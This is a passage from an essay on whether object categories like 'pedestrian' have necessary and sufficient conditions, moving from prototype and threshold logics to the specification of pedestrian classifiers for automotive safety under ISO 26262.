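Ordinary speakers may not use even the word "water" as Putnam supposed. Hampton reports that people in Malt's experiments considered a liquid's origin and purpose as well as its chemistry. Putnam could answer that these people were mistaken or using the word loosely.

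This view probably cannot supply an extension for "vehicle". Cars, sleds and elevators have no hidden composition in common, and a chemist could not find out whether elevators are vehicles by analysing them. Membership in some artefact categories does depend on facts that people cannot see. A perfect copy of a quarter is not a quarter, because no authorised mint made it. But defining a vehicle by its makers' intended purpose would exclude the horse on Rosch and Mervis's list, because nobody made the horse. Malt also found that appearance, as well as intended function, affected how people classified artefacts.

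"Pedestrian" is partly a word for people and partly for what they are doing. Putnam's view may help with the first part, since hidden facts distinguish a human being from a dummy, but it doesn't help with the second. When we are unsure whether the child on the kick scooter is a pedestrian, there is no further fact about her for science to discover, as there was about the composition of water.

Words for roles can also be hard to apply because their criteria may conflict. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) discuss research by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman on the word "scientist". One set of criteria concerns the tasks scientists carry out, and another concerns commitment to pursuing empirical knowledge. If someone meets only one set, whether people call them a scientist depends on which set they put first. "Pedestrian" probably has no such ideal, but its criteria can also conflict.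 For example, someone pushing a bicycle is on foot but has a vehicle with them.

Other people's use of a word might fix its extension instead. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles is still thinking about arthritis, but is wrong about it, because doctors know that it is a disease of the joints. But people may not defer to anyone in this way about what counts as a pedestrian. If they defer to the law, legislators decide the extension of "pedestrian" and could change it.

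Other theories tie a concept to the things that have sustained a pattern of behaviour. On Ruth Millikan's theory, for example, a concept refers to whatever made it useful, through natural selection or learning, to act on judgements that use it. Drivers learned to look out for pedestrians because they would otherwise have hit people. But they would also have hit children on scooters, so this history does not show where the category of pedestrians ends.

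### Combining categories with "and" and "not"

A predicate in a specification has to combine with others. In ordinary logic, Pet(x) ∧ Fish(x) is true of an object if and only if each part is true of it, and ¬Fish(x) is true of everything that is not a fish. Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic of 1965 replaces true and false with degrees from 0 to 1, which seems to suit categories with blurred edges. Its usual rules are:

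- "A and B" has the lower of the two degrees.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two degrees.
- "Not A" has 1 minus the degree of A.

In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that theories that use typicality as the degree of category membership do not correctly predict how people judge combined concepts. For example, a guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. If we give it 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, the rule for "and" takes the lower value, so it gets only 0.3 as a pet fish.

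Negation causes a worse problem. If an ostrich scores 0.5 as a bird, it also scores 0.5 as something that is not a bird. It therefore scores 0.5 as "a bird that is not a bird", which is impossible and should score 0. It also scores only 0.5 as "a bird or not a bird", which is true of everything and should score 1.

One reply is that the rules should not have used typicality as the degree of membership. An ostrich is fully a bird, so its degree of membership is 1, and the contradiction gets 0. A guppy is a pet and a fish, and therefore a pet fish, however typical it is of each. Osherson and Smith proposed something close to this, with a classical core for logical combinations and a prototype for recognition. This keeps the logic intact, but for most categories we again have to find the core.

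Changing the numbers doesn't solve the problem for real borderline cases. If "an elevator is a vehicle" is true to degree 0.5, then "an elevator is a vehicle and is not a vehicle" is still true to degree 0.5. Someone might accept this, since people do say that such things both are and aren't vehicles. But a half-true contradiction would be a serious problem in a proof about a braking system.

Jerry Fodor went further than Osherson and Smith and argued that concepts cannot be prototypes. His reason was that the meaning of a complex thought depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, and prototypes do not combine in this way. People may associate bright colours with pet fish, for example, without associating them with either pets or fish. Fodor accepted that concepts have prototypes, but thought that the concepts themselves were something else.

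Hampton replies that people often do not combine concepts logically. In his studies, people denied that chess is a sport but accepted it as a sport that is also a game. They said that a mushroom is neither a fruit nor a vegetable, but that it is a fruit or a vegetable. They also denied that a tent is a dwelling but accepted it as a dwelling that is not a building. These are judgements of membership, so we cannot explain them as ratings of typicality.

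Hampton thinks that people judge a combined category such as "happy child" by merging the two prototypes and comparing the item with the result. When people judged whether faces showed a "happy child", a more childlike face could look less happy and still qualify. In logic, a surplus on one condition cannot make up for a shortage on another. Hampton and Martin Jönsson also found that most people thought "All ravens are black" more likely to be true than "All jungle ravens are black", although the first statement cannot be true unless the second is.

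Fodor and Hampton disagree about what concepts are, but a specification writer has the more immediate problem that people's answers about categories may be inconsistent. If chess is not a sport, it cannot be a sport that is a game. If a company asks people in separate questions which objects are vehicles, which are toys and which are toy vehicles, they may call an object a toy vehicle but not a vehicle. No sets of toys and vehicles can fit those answers if a toy vehicle must belong to both.

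## Writing a similarity category as a logical formula

A similarity rule has a sharp boundary, so we should be able to write it as a definition. Take again the class of things that have at least two of the features a, b and c. No single feature is necessary or sufficient, but a thing belongs to the class if and only if it meets this condition:

(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

So the class has a family resemblance, and it also has a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. We can even write it as a list of separate conditions:

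(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c)

Something that lacks at most one of the features meets all three conditions in brackets, and something that lacks two or more fails at least one. Each condition is therefore necessary and the three together are sufficient, so this is a classical definition, provided that a condition may contain "or".

The same reasoning applies to any similarity rule with a cut-off. If an item belongs to a class exactly when its similarity to a prototype is at least 0.7, then a similarity of at least 0.7 is necessary and sufficient for membership. A class can therefore be based on similarity and still have necessary and sufficient conditions. Someone who thinks that "pedestrian" has none needs a further reason.

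### Counting features

The general rule is "at least k of n features". Written as a plain disjunction, it needs one term for each way of choosing k features from n, which means 210 terms for 6 of 10 features and 184,756 for 10 of 20.

The disjunction for "at least 6 of 10" needs at least 210 terms, however they are chosen. If an object has exactly six of the ten features, some term must be true of it. That term must require all six, since otherwise it would also be true of an object with only five. It is then false of any object with a different set of exactly six, so each of the 210 sets needs its own term. Writing the rule as a conjunction of disjunctions instead takes 252 conditions.

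Nobody would check an object against 184,756 combinations by hand. We would go down the list of 20 features and keep a tally, and we can put the tally into the logic by adding auxiliary symbols. Let s(i, j) mean that an object has at least j of the first i features, and let fᵢ mean that it has feature number i. Then

s(i, j) ⇔ s(i − 1, j) ∨ (s(i − 1, j − 1) ∧ fᵢ)

In words, an object has at least j of the first i features if it has at least j of the first i − 1, or if it has at least j − 1 of those and also has feature i. In the base cases, s(i, 0) is always true and s(0, j) is false for every j above 0. For "at least 10 of 20", i runs from 1 to 20 and j from 1 to 10, so 200 short lines define the class, and an object belongs to it if s(20, 10) is true.

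The tally is much shorter than the disjunction because it records how many features an object has, not which ones. There are 252 ways to have exactly five of the first ten features, and the same number for the last ten. The disjunction needs a separate term for each of the 63,504 combinations, whereas the tally represents all 252 ways for the first ten with the single symbol s(10, 5).

In *Perceptron Connectives in Knowledge Representation*, Galliani, Righetti and colleagues do the same for features with different weights. They write out in logic a circuit for adding binary numbers, with new symbols for the digits and carries, and then compare the total with a threshold. They prove that the length of the result grows only polynomially with the length of the original rule. An object's features fix the values of all the new symbols, so adding these symbols does not change which objects belong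 to the class.

A count also partly answers Wittgenstein's objection that a disjunction covers only the kinds of game its author thought of. "At least 6 of 10" admits 386 combinations of features, and no one needs to have imagined them all. It still excludes a new game that has none of the ten features.

### Regions around prototypes

Features such as height and width vary continuously, so we cannot simply count them. Suppose we describe containers by their width x and height y in centimetres, and our prototypes are a cup at (8, 8), a bowl at (16, 6) and a vase at (8, 20). A container counts as a cup if no other prototype is closer to it, measured in a straight line. To find the boundary between cups and bowls, we compare the squared distances:

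(x − 8)² + (y − 8)² ≤ (x − 16)² + (y − 6)²

When we multiply this out, x² and y² appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves 4x − y ≤ 41. The same calculation for the vase gives y ≤ 14. So

Cup(x, y) ⇔ (4x − y ≤ 41) ∧ (y ≤ 14)

A container 10 cm wide and 9 cm high is a cup, because 40 − 9 is 31, but one 14 cm wide and 7 cm high is not a cup, because 56 − 7 is 49. Each inequality is necessary and together they are sufficient, so the rule about similarity to prototypes is equivalent to a classical definition. In general, such a definition needs at most one linear inequality for each rival prototype.

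Each inequality admits everything on one side of a straight line. The region that satisfies all the inequalities is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region has no outer limit in some directions, and the rule also classifies a thimble as a cup, because a thimble is even less like a bowl or a vase. We could exclude thimbles by also requiring a cup to be within 6 cm of its prototype. The region would then have a curved edge but would still be convex.

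The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a theory of concepts on such regions. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) explains that a conceptual space has dimensions such as weight, height, hue and brightness, and that similar things are close together. Dimensions that belong together, such as those of colour, form a domain. A property like "red" is a convex region of one domain, while a concept like "apple" combines properties from several domains, which may differ in importance.

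In this theory, we can take the centre of a convex region as the prototype and treat closeness to the centre as typicality, as *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes. We can also start with prototypes and use them to divide the space into regions, as we did for containers. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi diagram.

Gärdenfors supports convexity with evidence about how people divide up colours, and by arguing that convex regions are easy to learn. But according to *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024), his constructions assume either the convex regions or the prototypes. A specification writer can therefore use the geometry to work out what follows from a choice of prototypes, but not to choose them.

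The result also depends on how we measure distance. With the city-block distance from the earlier models, the boundary between cup and bowl is at a width of 11 cm for containers up to 6 cm high, increases linearly to 13 cm at a height of 8 cm, and stays at 13 cm for taller ones. The cup region is then no longer convex in the ordinary sense, but we can still define it exactly with a few inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

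*Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) instead defines "between" by the distance measure in use. With city-block distance, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes count as convex. Such a box fits badly when features vary together, as age and height do in children. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) loosens the requirement to star-shaped regions, in which only the points between a member and the region's centre have to belong. It illustrates this with the concepts "adult" and "child".

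An exemplar rule with a cut-off defines a set just as exactly, but the set is generally not convex. In the earlier example, class A had instances at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The exemplar model puts each in A with a probability of 0.95, but gives the point halfway between them only 0.39. With a cut-off of 0.5, A therefore includes both instances but not the halfway point.

A simpler exemplar rule puts each item in the class of its nearest exemplar. With straight-line distance, each exemplar then has its own convex region, and a class is the union of its exemplars' regions. The definition of the class may be very long, but it needs only linear inequalities, "and" and "or".

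### Threshold operators

Computer scientists have developed logics for writing definitions of this kind directly. Many are description logics, which programs use to store and reason about knowledge of classes. *The Probabilistic Description Logic BALC* (2020) notes that a class in a description logic corresponds to a one-place predicate in ordinary logic. The class of pedestrians, for example, could correspond to Pedestrian(x).

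ALC, a standard description logic, has "and", "or" and "not", and can express relations such as "has some part that is a disc brake". A program can work out whether one class must be contained in another, or whether a set of statements is consistent. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete in ALC, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the knowledge base.

Porello, Kutz and colleagues, in *A Toothful of Concepts*, added an operator that they call the "tooth". It takes a list of features, a weight for each one and a threshold t:

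x belongs to the class ⇔ the weights of the features that x has add up to at least t

If every weight is 1, a threshold of k means "at least k of the n features". The operator suits classes whose members need enough of the listed features but not all of them. An elephant, for example, may lack tusks. Weights can also be negative: in a rule for diagnosing flu, spots could have a negative weight because a fever with spots suggests chickenpox.

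A large enough weight makes a feature necessary. In an example from Galliani and colleagues, students need 12 credits from four courses worth 10, 1, 2 and 2. The three small courses add up to only 5, so no student can reach 12 without the 10-credit course. A specification writer could use a weight like this to exclude mannequins from the class of pedestrians.

A single threshold on the weighted sum of individual features cannot define some categories, such as "exactly one of a and b". An object with neither feature must score below the threshold, and adding either feature must raise the score enough to reach it. Both weights must therefore be positive, so an object with both features scores even higher and is wrongly included. Porello and colleagues solve this by treating "a and b" as a third feature with a weight of −2.

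Adding the operator to ALC makes no new classes definable, because every threshold rule has an equivalent disjunction. It makes definitions shorter, and reasoning remains EXPTIME-complete because the operator can be translated into binary addition. The translation assumes a logic with "and", "or" and "not", so the result does not cover more limited logics designed for faster reasoning.

In *Succinctness and Complexity of ALC with Counting Perceptrons*, Galliani, Kutz and Troquard use an example from Florida law. The state's Felony Score Sheet gives 16 points for cocaine possession as the primary offence and 18 for each moderate injury to a victim. Any total above 44 makes prison compulsory, so cocaine possession with two such injuries, which scores 52, leads to prison. The basic operator needs a separate feature for each possible number of injuries. Their extended operator can count the injuries,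 which also lets it express "has as many daughters as sons", something ALC cannot do. Reasoning with the extended operator is still EXPTIME-complete.

Their formula contains a small mistake. They describe prison as compulsory only if the total is greater than 44, but the operator tests for at least 44, so the formula wrongly makes prison compulsory for someone with exactly 44 points. An exact definition can still be wrong, but writing down the cut-off makes this kind of error easier to find.

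Threshold rules may also be easier to read than disjunctions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri, 2022) found that people generally worked faster with threshold rules, and that those less familiar with logic considered them easier to understand. The results depended on the task and on the type of disjunction. With a disjunction, a single term explains why an object qualifies, an advantage that *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) relies on.

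### Distance from a prototype

In *Quantitative Methods for Similarity in Description Logics*, Ecke (2016) explains why someone might prefer to define a class by its distance from a prototype. Cups are typically small, round, open at the top and used for drinking. But some cups are square, measuring cups may hold flour, and toddlers' cups have lids. Adding a term to a disjunction for each exception would be clumsy, and we would probably miss some.

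*Reasoning with prototypes in the description logic ALC using weighted tree automata* (Baader and Ecke, 2016) starts with a function d that gives every object a distance from the prototype. The operator P≤n(d) defines the class of all objects at a distance of n or less. A similar operator with "greater than" defines the objects that are too far away to belong.

They specify the distance functions with weighted tree automata, abstract machines that calculate a distance from an object's features and its relations to other objects. This makes the logic flexible, but reasoning about it requires automata too. Galliani and colleagues consider their own operator more direct, because it adds up weights without changing how the logic interprets classes. It is also easier to adopt, because their translation lets people use existing ALC software.

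Other logics have related operators. Fernández Gil and Marantidis, in *Towards Extending the Description Logic FL0 with Threshold Concepts*, use a distance function for a more limited language. The software in *Fuzzy OWL 2 Reasoning* (2026) has threshold and weighted-sum operators for classes with degrees of membership. Its threshold operator returns an object's degree of membership if that degree is high enough and 0 otherwise, so a specification that requires a yes or no would still have to convert the result.

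### Reasoning about typical members

*A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (Lieto and Pozzato, 2018) presents a logic for typical properties, in which T(C) stands for the most normal members of a class C. A writer can state that all sumo wrestlers are athletes, that typical athletes are fit, and that typical sumo wrestlers are not. If we know only that Roberto is an athlete, we can conclude that he is fit. If we know that Hiroyuki is a sumo wrestler, we can conclude that he is not fit, because the more specific information takes priority.

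Each statement about typical members also has a degree of belief above 0.5. Suppose we believe to degree 0.8 that typical athletes are fit, to 0.8 that typical sumo wrestlers are not, and to 0.95 that typical athletes are young. Lieto and Pozzato consider every scenario in which some of these statements hold and others do not. The scenario in which only the two statements about athletes hold has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.152.

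They use such scenarios to address the pet fish problem. They select a scenario that is consistent with what is already known and favours the typical properties of the main noun, usually the last. A typical pet fish therefore need not be furry, although typical pets are. Reasoning in this logic is again EXPTIME-complete.

Typicality logics still leave Pedestrian(x) undefined. As Ecke objects, they let us guess the properties of something we already know is in a class, but not work out which things belong to it. From "typical pedestrians are upright" and the fact that someone is a pedestrian, a program can infer that the person is probably upright, but it cannot infer from an upright shape that the object is a pedestrian. Even inferring that a pedestrian is upright could be dangerous, since a vehicle also has to brake for one who has fallen over.

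### Choosing features, weights and cut-offs

Suppose that we write a threshold rule for pedestrians with three features:

- Being human has a weight of 3.
- Having a foot on the ground has a weight of 1.
- Moving without wheels has a weight of 1.

A woman walking across the road scores 5 and a plastic bag blowing across it scores 1. A child pushing herself along on a kick scooter scores 4. The child counts as a pedestrian if the cut-off is 4 but not if it is 5. Both rules are exact and both classify the woman and the bag correctly, so we have no logical reason to prefer either.

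The features cause more trouble than the cut-off. When the child lifts her foot to glide, her score falls to 3, so with a cut-off of 4 she no longer counts as a pedestrian until she pushes off again. A person in a wheelchair and a moving cyclist also score 3. They have the same features on our list, so no change to the weights or the cut-off can include the wheelchair user and exclude the cyclist. We have to find another feature, and we only know to look for one because we already had a view about who should count. The existing features may also need definitions, since "human" is itself an object class.

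An authority may set the weights, as in Florida, or a program can learn them from examples. *In a Nutshell* (Galliani, Righetti and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple threshold rules predicted the molecular functions of yeast proteins about as accurately as rules from much less readable learning methods. *Concept Combination in Weighted DL* (Righetti, Galliani and Masolo, 2023) learned weights from data on how people describe typical members. Lieto and Pozzato let whoever applies the logic set the degrees of belief. Weights learned from labelled examples depend on how people decided which examples belong to the category.

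The resulting set may not be the class that people mean. A threshold rule can reproduce some of the ways people depart from ordinary logic. According to Kutz, in *The Perceptron and the Tooth*, researchers have used such rules to model inconsistencies like the one Hampton found with chess. The combined category "sport that is a game" has its own weights and threshold, so chess can meet that threshold without meeting the one for "sport". But it is then no longer valid to infer that something is a sport from the fact that it is a sport that is a game. Using the ordinary "and" instead makes the inference valid, but the formula will not match how some people use the term it is supposed to define.

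## The argument that object classes cannot be fully specified

Safety engineers met the problem of undefined classes through ISO 26262, a standard for cars that the International Organization for Standardization published in November 2011. It describes how to develop a car's electrical and electronic systems so that malfunctions don't hurt anyone. Its methods work only if engineers can completely specify what each piece of software has to do, and then check the software against that specification. Several writers have doubted that anyone can do this for software that recognises pedestrians. One version of the argument is that "pedestrian" has no necessary and sufficient conditions.

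### From incomplete models to human categories

This doubt arose soon after the standard was published. In 2012, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, described development as a series of steps in which engineers turn a broad goal into increasingly detailed functions from inputs to outputs. Each step relies on a model of the world. For example, airbag designers start from the goal that the airbag should open in an accident, then replace "accident" with an acceleration above some threshold. This model is complete, because it gives an answer for every acceleration, but it is too simple. The paper cites a German court case in which a pothole caused the same acceleration as a crash and set off the airbag.

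They thought object recognition had a different problem, which they called underspecification. Engineers have no rule to start from, only samples, such as thousands of hours of driving video with the correct classifications. They choose a general type of function and adjust it until it fits the samples, which can go wrong if the type is unsuitable. For example, a straight line may pass close to a few points on a wave, but no adjustment will turn it into a wave. The samples are the only specification, so software that handles them all correctly has met it, even if the software later violates the safety goal. Testing the parts is little help, since a network may have learned the wrong thing even if all its artificial neurons work properly.

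Spanfelner and colleagues argue from complexity, and their argument does not depend on Wittgenstein or Rosch. They assume that every case has a correct classification, but that there are too many cases to describe.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cited the earlier paper and added a new reason. They asked how one would specify pedestrian recognition. A vehicle operates in a human world, so it has to recognise human categories, and they wrote that there was evidence that rules can specify such categories only partly and that examples are needed as well. They therefore recommended that developers use machine learning for a safety requirement only if they cannot specify it well enough to program it conventionally. In their view, developers could program "detect obstacles within 10 meters" but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters".

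Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) also gave complexity as the main reason in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, a white paper from European research institutes and companies. They wanted perception software to detect everything that affects the vehicle's decisions and nothing else, but it was unclear to them how to write this in a formal language. They regarded the training data as an implicit specification. They also asked when a list of relevant objects that begins with cars, bikes, pedestrians and wheelchairs would be long enough. This resembles Wittgenstein's difficulty with listing the kinds of game, although their list is of classes rather than of kinds within one class.

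More recent standards offer a way to proceed without a complete specification. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light, and ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in safety-critical vehicle systems. Under ISO 21448, developers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example that it is no greater than with a competent human driver. One of the paper's cases is a hazard unrelated to the meaning of a word, in which the software wrongly identifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving and the driver lets go of the wheel.

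In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues had similarly proposed estimating how often a system would violate its safety goals and comparing the result with an accepted rate. Engineers can do this without settling whether "pedestrian" has a definition, but they still have to decide which test results count as failures. For example, if the vehicle doesn't brake for a child on a kick scooter, they have to decide whether it missed a pedestrian.

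### The steps of the argument

Salay and Czarnecki do not set out their argument as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Driving requirements use human categories such as "pedestrian".
2. These categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions.
3. A complete specification of a classifier fixes one correct output for every input, so it needs necessary and sufficient conditions in terms that someone can check on the input.
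4. Therefore nobody can completely specify a pedestrian classifier.

They treat the classifier as a function F that takes an image I, which is an array of pixels, and returns yes or no. A specification consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the result:

∀I (pre(I) → post(I, F(I)))

Whenever the input meets the first condition, the input and output together must meet the second. A specification is complete if it permits exactly one output for every legal input. A partial specification must permit at least one output for each legal input, but may permit more.

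We can prove the link between a complete specification and necessary and sufficient conditions in a few lines. Suppose that a specification fixes one answer for every image, and let C be the condition of being an image whose fixed answer is yes. Any classifier that meets the specification then satisfies

F(I) = yes ⇔ C(I)

so C is both necessary and sufficient. In the other direction, if we have such a condition, "answer yes if C holds and no otherwise" is a complete specification.

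The proof is sound, but C is a condition on images. The claim that human categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions is about the categories themselves, and the members of the category "pedestrian" are people. A class of people could have a definition even if no usable condition picks out the images that show them, and a class without a definition might still be easy to pick out in images. The argument therefore needs a further premise that connects whether a category can be defined to whether a usable condition can pick out images of its members.

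Salay and Czarnecki give an example of each kind of condition. Being less than 8 feet tall is supposed to be necessary for being a pedestrian. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture, is supposed to be sufficient. They add that each holds "with high likelihood", and they need that qualification. The first condition is not strictly necessary, because Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches. The second is not strictly sufficient, because a shop mannequin has all the right body parts.

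### The body-part formula

Salay and Czarnecki also write the condition about body parts in logic:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I (Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′)

The formula requires an object with two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head. It leaves out the standing posture and omits h from the list of connected parts, so a dummy with its detached head lying beside it would satisfy the formula. These slips are easy to correct, and Salay and Czarnecki do not offer the formula as a definition of "pedestrian" anyway, because a pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, have only one arm, or have their head hidden behind another object.

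Their main worry is that the formula replaces one undefined word with four others. To check whether an image satisfies it, we need to know what counts as a leg, an arm, a torso and a head. If we define a leg as a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot, we have four more words to define. Rosch similarly noticed that people cannot identify the seat of a chair without recognising the chair.

This regress alone does not show that nobody can specify a pedestrian. Every definition eventually uses terms that it does not define. Our definition of an odd number used "integer", and if we defined that with "zero" and "successor", we would probably stop there. Nobody concludes from this that odd numbers cannot be specified. We can safely stop once we reach terms that people apply reliably, which is what Jackson's designations were for. People are good at telling legs from arms, so "leg" can be one of those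 terms.

The software cannot use the word "leg" as a person does. Its input is an array of numbers for brightness and colour, so the chain of definitions has to end in something the software can calculate from those numbers. Salay and Czarnecki recognise this and suggest specifying a pedestrian with a wire-frame model of the body, with jointed, movable parts, which software can compare directly with an image. But the version they mention, called a deformable part model, still has to learn partly from examples, so the last step of the specification depends on the examples it was meant to replace.

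### Checking software without a specification

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 engineers could still use without a specification. The standard recommends methods for verification, such as inspecting the program, and methods for testing it. The strength of each recommendation depends on how much risk a function carries, on a scale of four levels from A to D. For each level a, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the score

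S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all the methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 for a method that the standard highly recommends at that level and 1 for one it merely recommends. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 0.50 | 0.52 |
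| A specification, but people cannot interpret the program | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About half of the methods, by weight, can still be used without a specification. Some of them can because people already know what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone who reads through a pedestrian classifier can spot bad reasoning, since everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

That works only if the program is readable, and a trained neural network generally is not. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for software that lacks both a specification and readable workings. But removing readability as well cannot make more methods applicable, so the score can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The figures depend on a yes-or-no judgement about each method, and losing half the methods may remove more or less than half of their combined assurance.

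The scores do not depend on why the specification is missing. Engineers lose the same methods whether "pedestrian" has no definition or has one they cannot translate into a condition on images.

### Does "pedestrian" lack a definition?

Salay and Czarnecki cite one psychological source, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, for the claim that rules can only partly specify human categories. Its conclusion is that people use both rules and remembered examples to classify things, which doesn't establish whether the categories have necessary and sufficient conditions. In Medin and Schaffer's experiment, for example, people seem to have relied on remembered cards, but class A contained exactly five cards, so a list of those five would define it.

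McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of disagreements about category membership would have been a better source. Even so, doubts about whether bookends are furniture would be weak evidence about the meaning of "pedestrian".

The claim is also too general. "Square" and "odd number" are human categories, and both have definitions. Even among everyday objects, Rosch and her colleagues found that cars share many attributes, so it is hard to argue that a lack of common attributes makes "car" impossible to define. Any similarity rule with a cut-off gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so the claim has to mean that no such conditions match the way people use the word.

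In another paper, the same two researchers defined "pedestrian" themselves. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, describe a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. In logic, this is

Pedestrian(x) ⇔ Person(x) ∧ InRoad(x) ∧ ¬Occupant(x) ∧ ¬Rider(x)

This is a classical definition, and a good one. It covers people with one arm, whom the body-part formula missed, as well as people who have fallen over or are pushing a bicycle. It excludes people riding bicycles, and also mannequins and plastic bags, since they are not people.

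The remaining hard cases depend on how the words in the definition are interpreted. The child on the kick scooter is a pedestrian unless using a kick scooter makes her a rider. Salay and Czarnecki counted a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian in their report, but under this definition that person is one only if a wheelchair is not a vehicle. Someone on the pavement is a pedestrian only if the pavement is part of the road. Czarnecki and Salay accept that people may interpret a concept's definition differently. They list this as one of seven sources of uncertainty in perception, and suggest measuring it by how often the people who label images disagree.

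The remaining term is "person". Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person, but their difficult cases, such as embryos, are not objects a vehicle has to detect on the road. A dead body in the road might be a borderline case, though the vehicle should avoid it whatever we call it. An engineer who is unsure whether a figure at the roadside is a human being or a dummy can walk up to it and find out. So even if nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a person, it is clear enough whether the word applies to almost anything a vehicle will meet.

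In their later paper *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) still cite Wittgenstein and Rosch against the classical theory, but they attribute the difficulty to what images can show. They argue that classes such as pedestrian, cyclist and car depend mainly on conceptual features, not visual ones. Something is a cyclist because it has one or more wheels, carries a rider and moves by the rider's effort, whatever it looks like. They also refer to the "conceptual definition" of a cyclist, which seems inconsistent with the claim that such classes cannot be defined.

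Their example of recumbent bicycles, whose riders lean back with their legs in front of them, shows how the two kinds of feature can differ. These cyclists look like each other but not much like cyclists on ordinary bicycles. Pictures of cyclists therefore fall into several groups, each with its own typical appearance, which we could easily mistake for a family resemblance. But all cyclists propel the thing they are riding. Mandelbaum had similarly suggested that games might share a feature we cannot see by looking at the players.

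Salay and Czarnecki infer that a network trained only on images of objects can never classify them perfectly, however many examples it has. They then raise the objection that a vehicle can access conceptual features only through its sensors, so any reasoning about those features must ultimately rely on visual features. This would seem to imply that visual features are enough.

They answer with the example of a bicycle decorated with flowers. The flowers may mislead a fast classifier that has learned what cyclists usually look like. Slower reasoning could recognise the flowers and then conclude that they make no difference to whether the person is a cyclist. Without such reasoning, the classifier would have to learn the appearance of everything that might turn up on or near a bicycle.

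This is a good reason to expect a cyclist classifier to make mistakes in practice, but not to think that perfect accuracy is impossible, because the picture in this example contains all the information needed to classify it. To show that no classifier could be perfect, Salay and Czarnecki would need pictures that we cannot classify with certainty however long we reason about them, such as a picture of a mannequin that looks exactly like a person.

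### Stop signs and pixels

We can test how much family resemblance contributes to the difficulty of specifying object classes by choosing a class that certainly has a definition. US regulations require a stop sign to be a red octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white capitals. Other countries use other designs, such as Japan's red triangle, but a vehicle that drives only in the United States can ignore them. If the lack of a definition were the main obstacle, a classifier for US stop signs should be easy to specify completely.

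Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and a stop sign fills a square of 75 by 75 pixels. The square can be in about 1.86 million positions (1,846 × 1,006). If the sign is at the left of one image and at the right of another, the two images may have no red pixels in the same place. At ten times the distance, the sign is 7 or 8 pixels across, too small for anyone to read the word on it. Low sun can make it look almost black, and snow or a branch may cover part of it.

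No particular pixel has to be red in every image of a stop sign, and a red pixel isn't enough to make an image one of a stop sign. The signs themselves are nearly identical, but their images, described pixel by pixel, have the overlapping structure that Wittgenstein saw in games. A programmer could search for red regions with eight corners. This would find many stop signs, but it would miss one half covered with snow and might accept a red octagonal advertisement.

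We can write an exact condition by referring to the scene in front of the camera:

StopImage(I) ⇔ ∃s (HasStopSign(s) ∧ Camera(s) = I)

An image I meets this condition if some possible scene s contains a stop sign and would make the camera produce exactly that image. To check the condition, software would have to search through possible scenes, and no one has a complete list of those. The condition also admits too many images. A billboard with a life-size photograph of a stop sign could produce the same pixels as a real sign, and an image of the billboard alone would then meet the condition.

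No other condition on the pixels could do better with those two scenes. If both scenes produce the same array of numbers, a classifier has to give the same answer for both, and one answer will be wrong. What is in front of the camera then does not determine a single correct output for each input. In such cases, a complete specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense cannot match the facts, no matter how exactly the regulations define a stop sign.

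The same argument applies to pedestrians if we replace HasStopSign with HasPedestrian in the formula and the billboard with a realistic mannequin. The only extra difficulty is that in a few scenes, like the one with the child on the scooter, we may not know whether HasPedestrian is true.

Airbags have the opposite problem. "Accident" is a loose word, and it is hard to say exactly how gentle a bump must be not to count as one. But the designers could specify when the airbag opens, because the sensor measures acceleration and any threshold settles every case. They had no guarantee that the threshold matched the accidents they cared about, and in the case of the pothole it did not.

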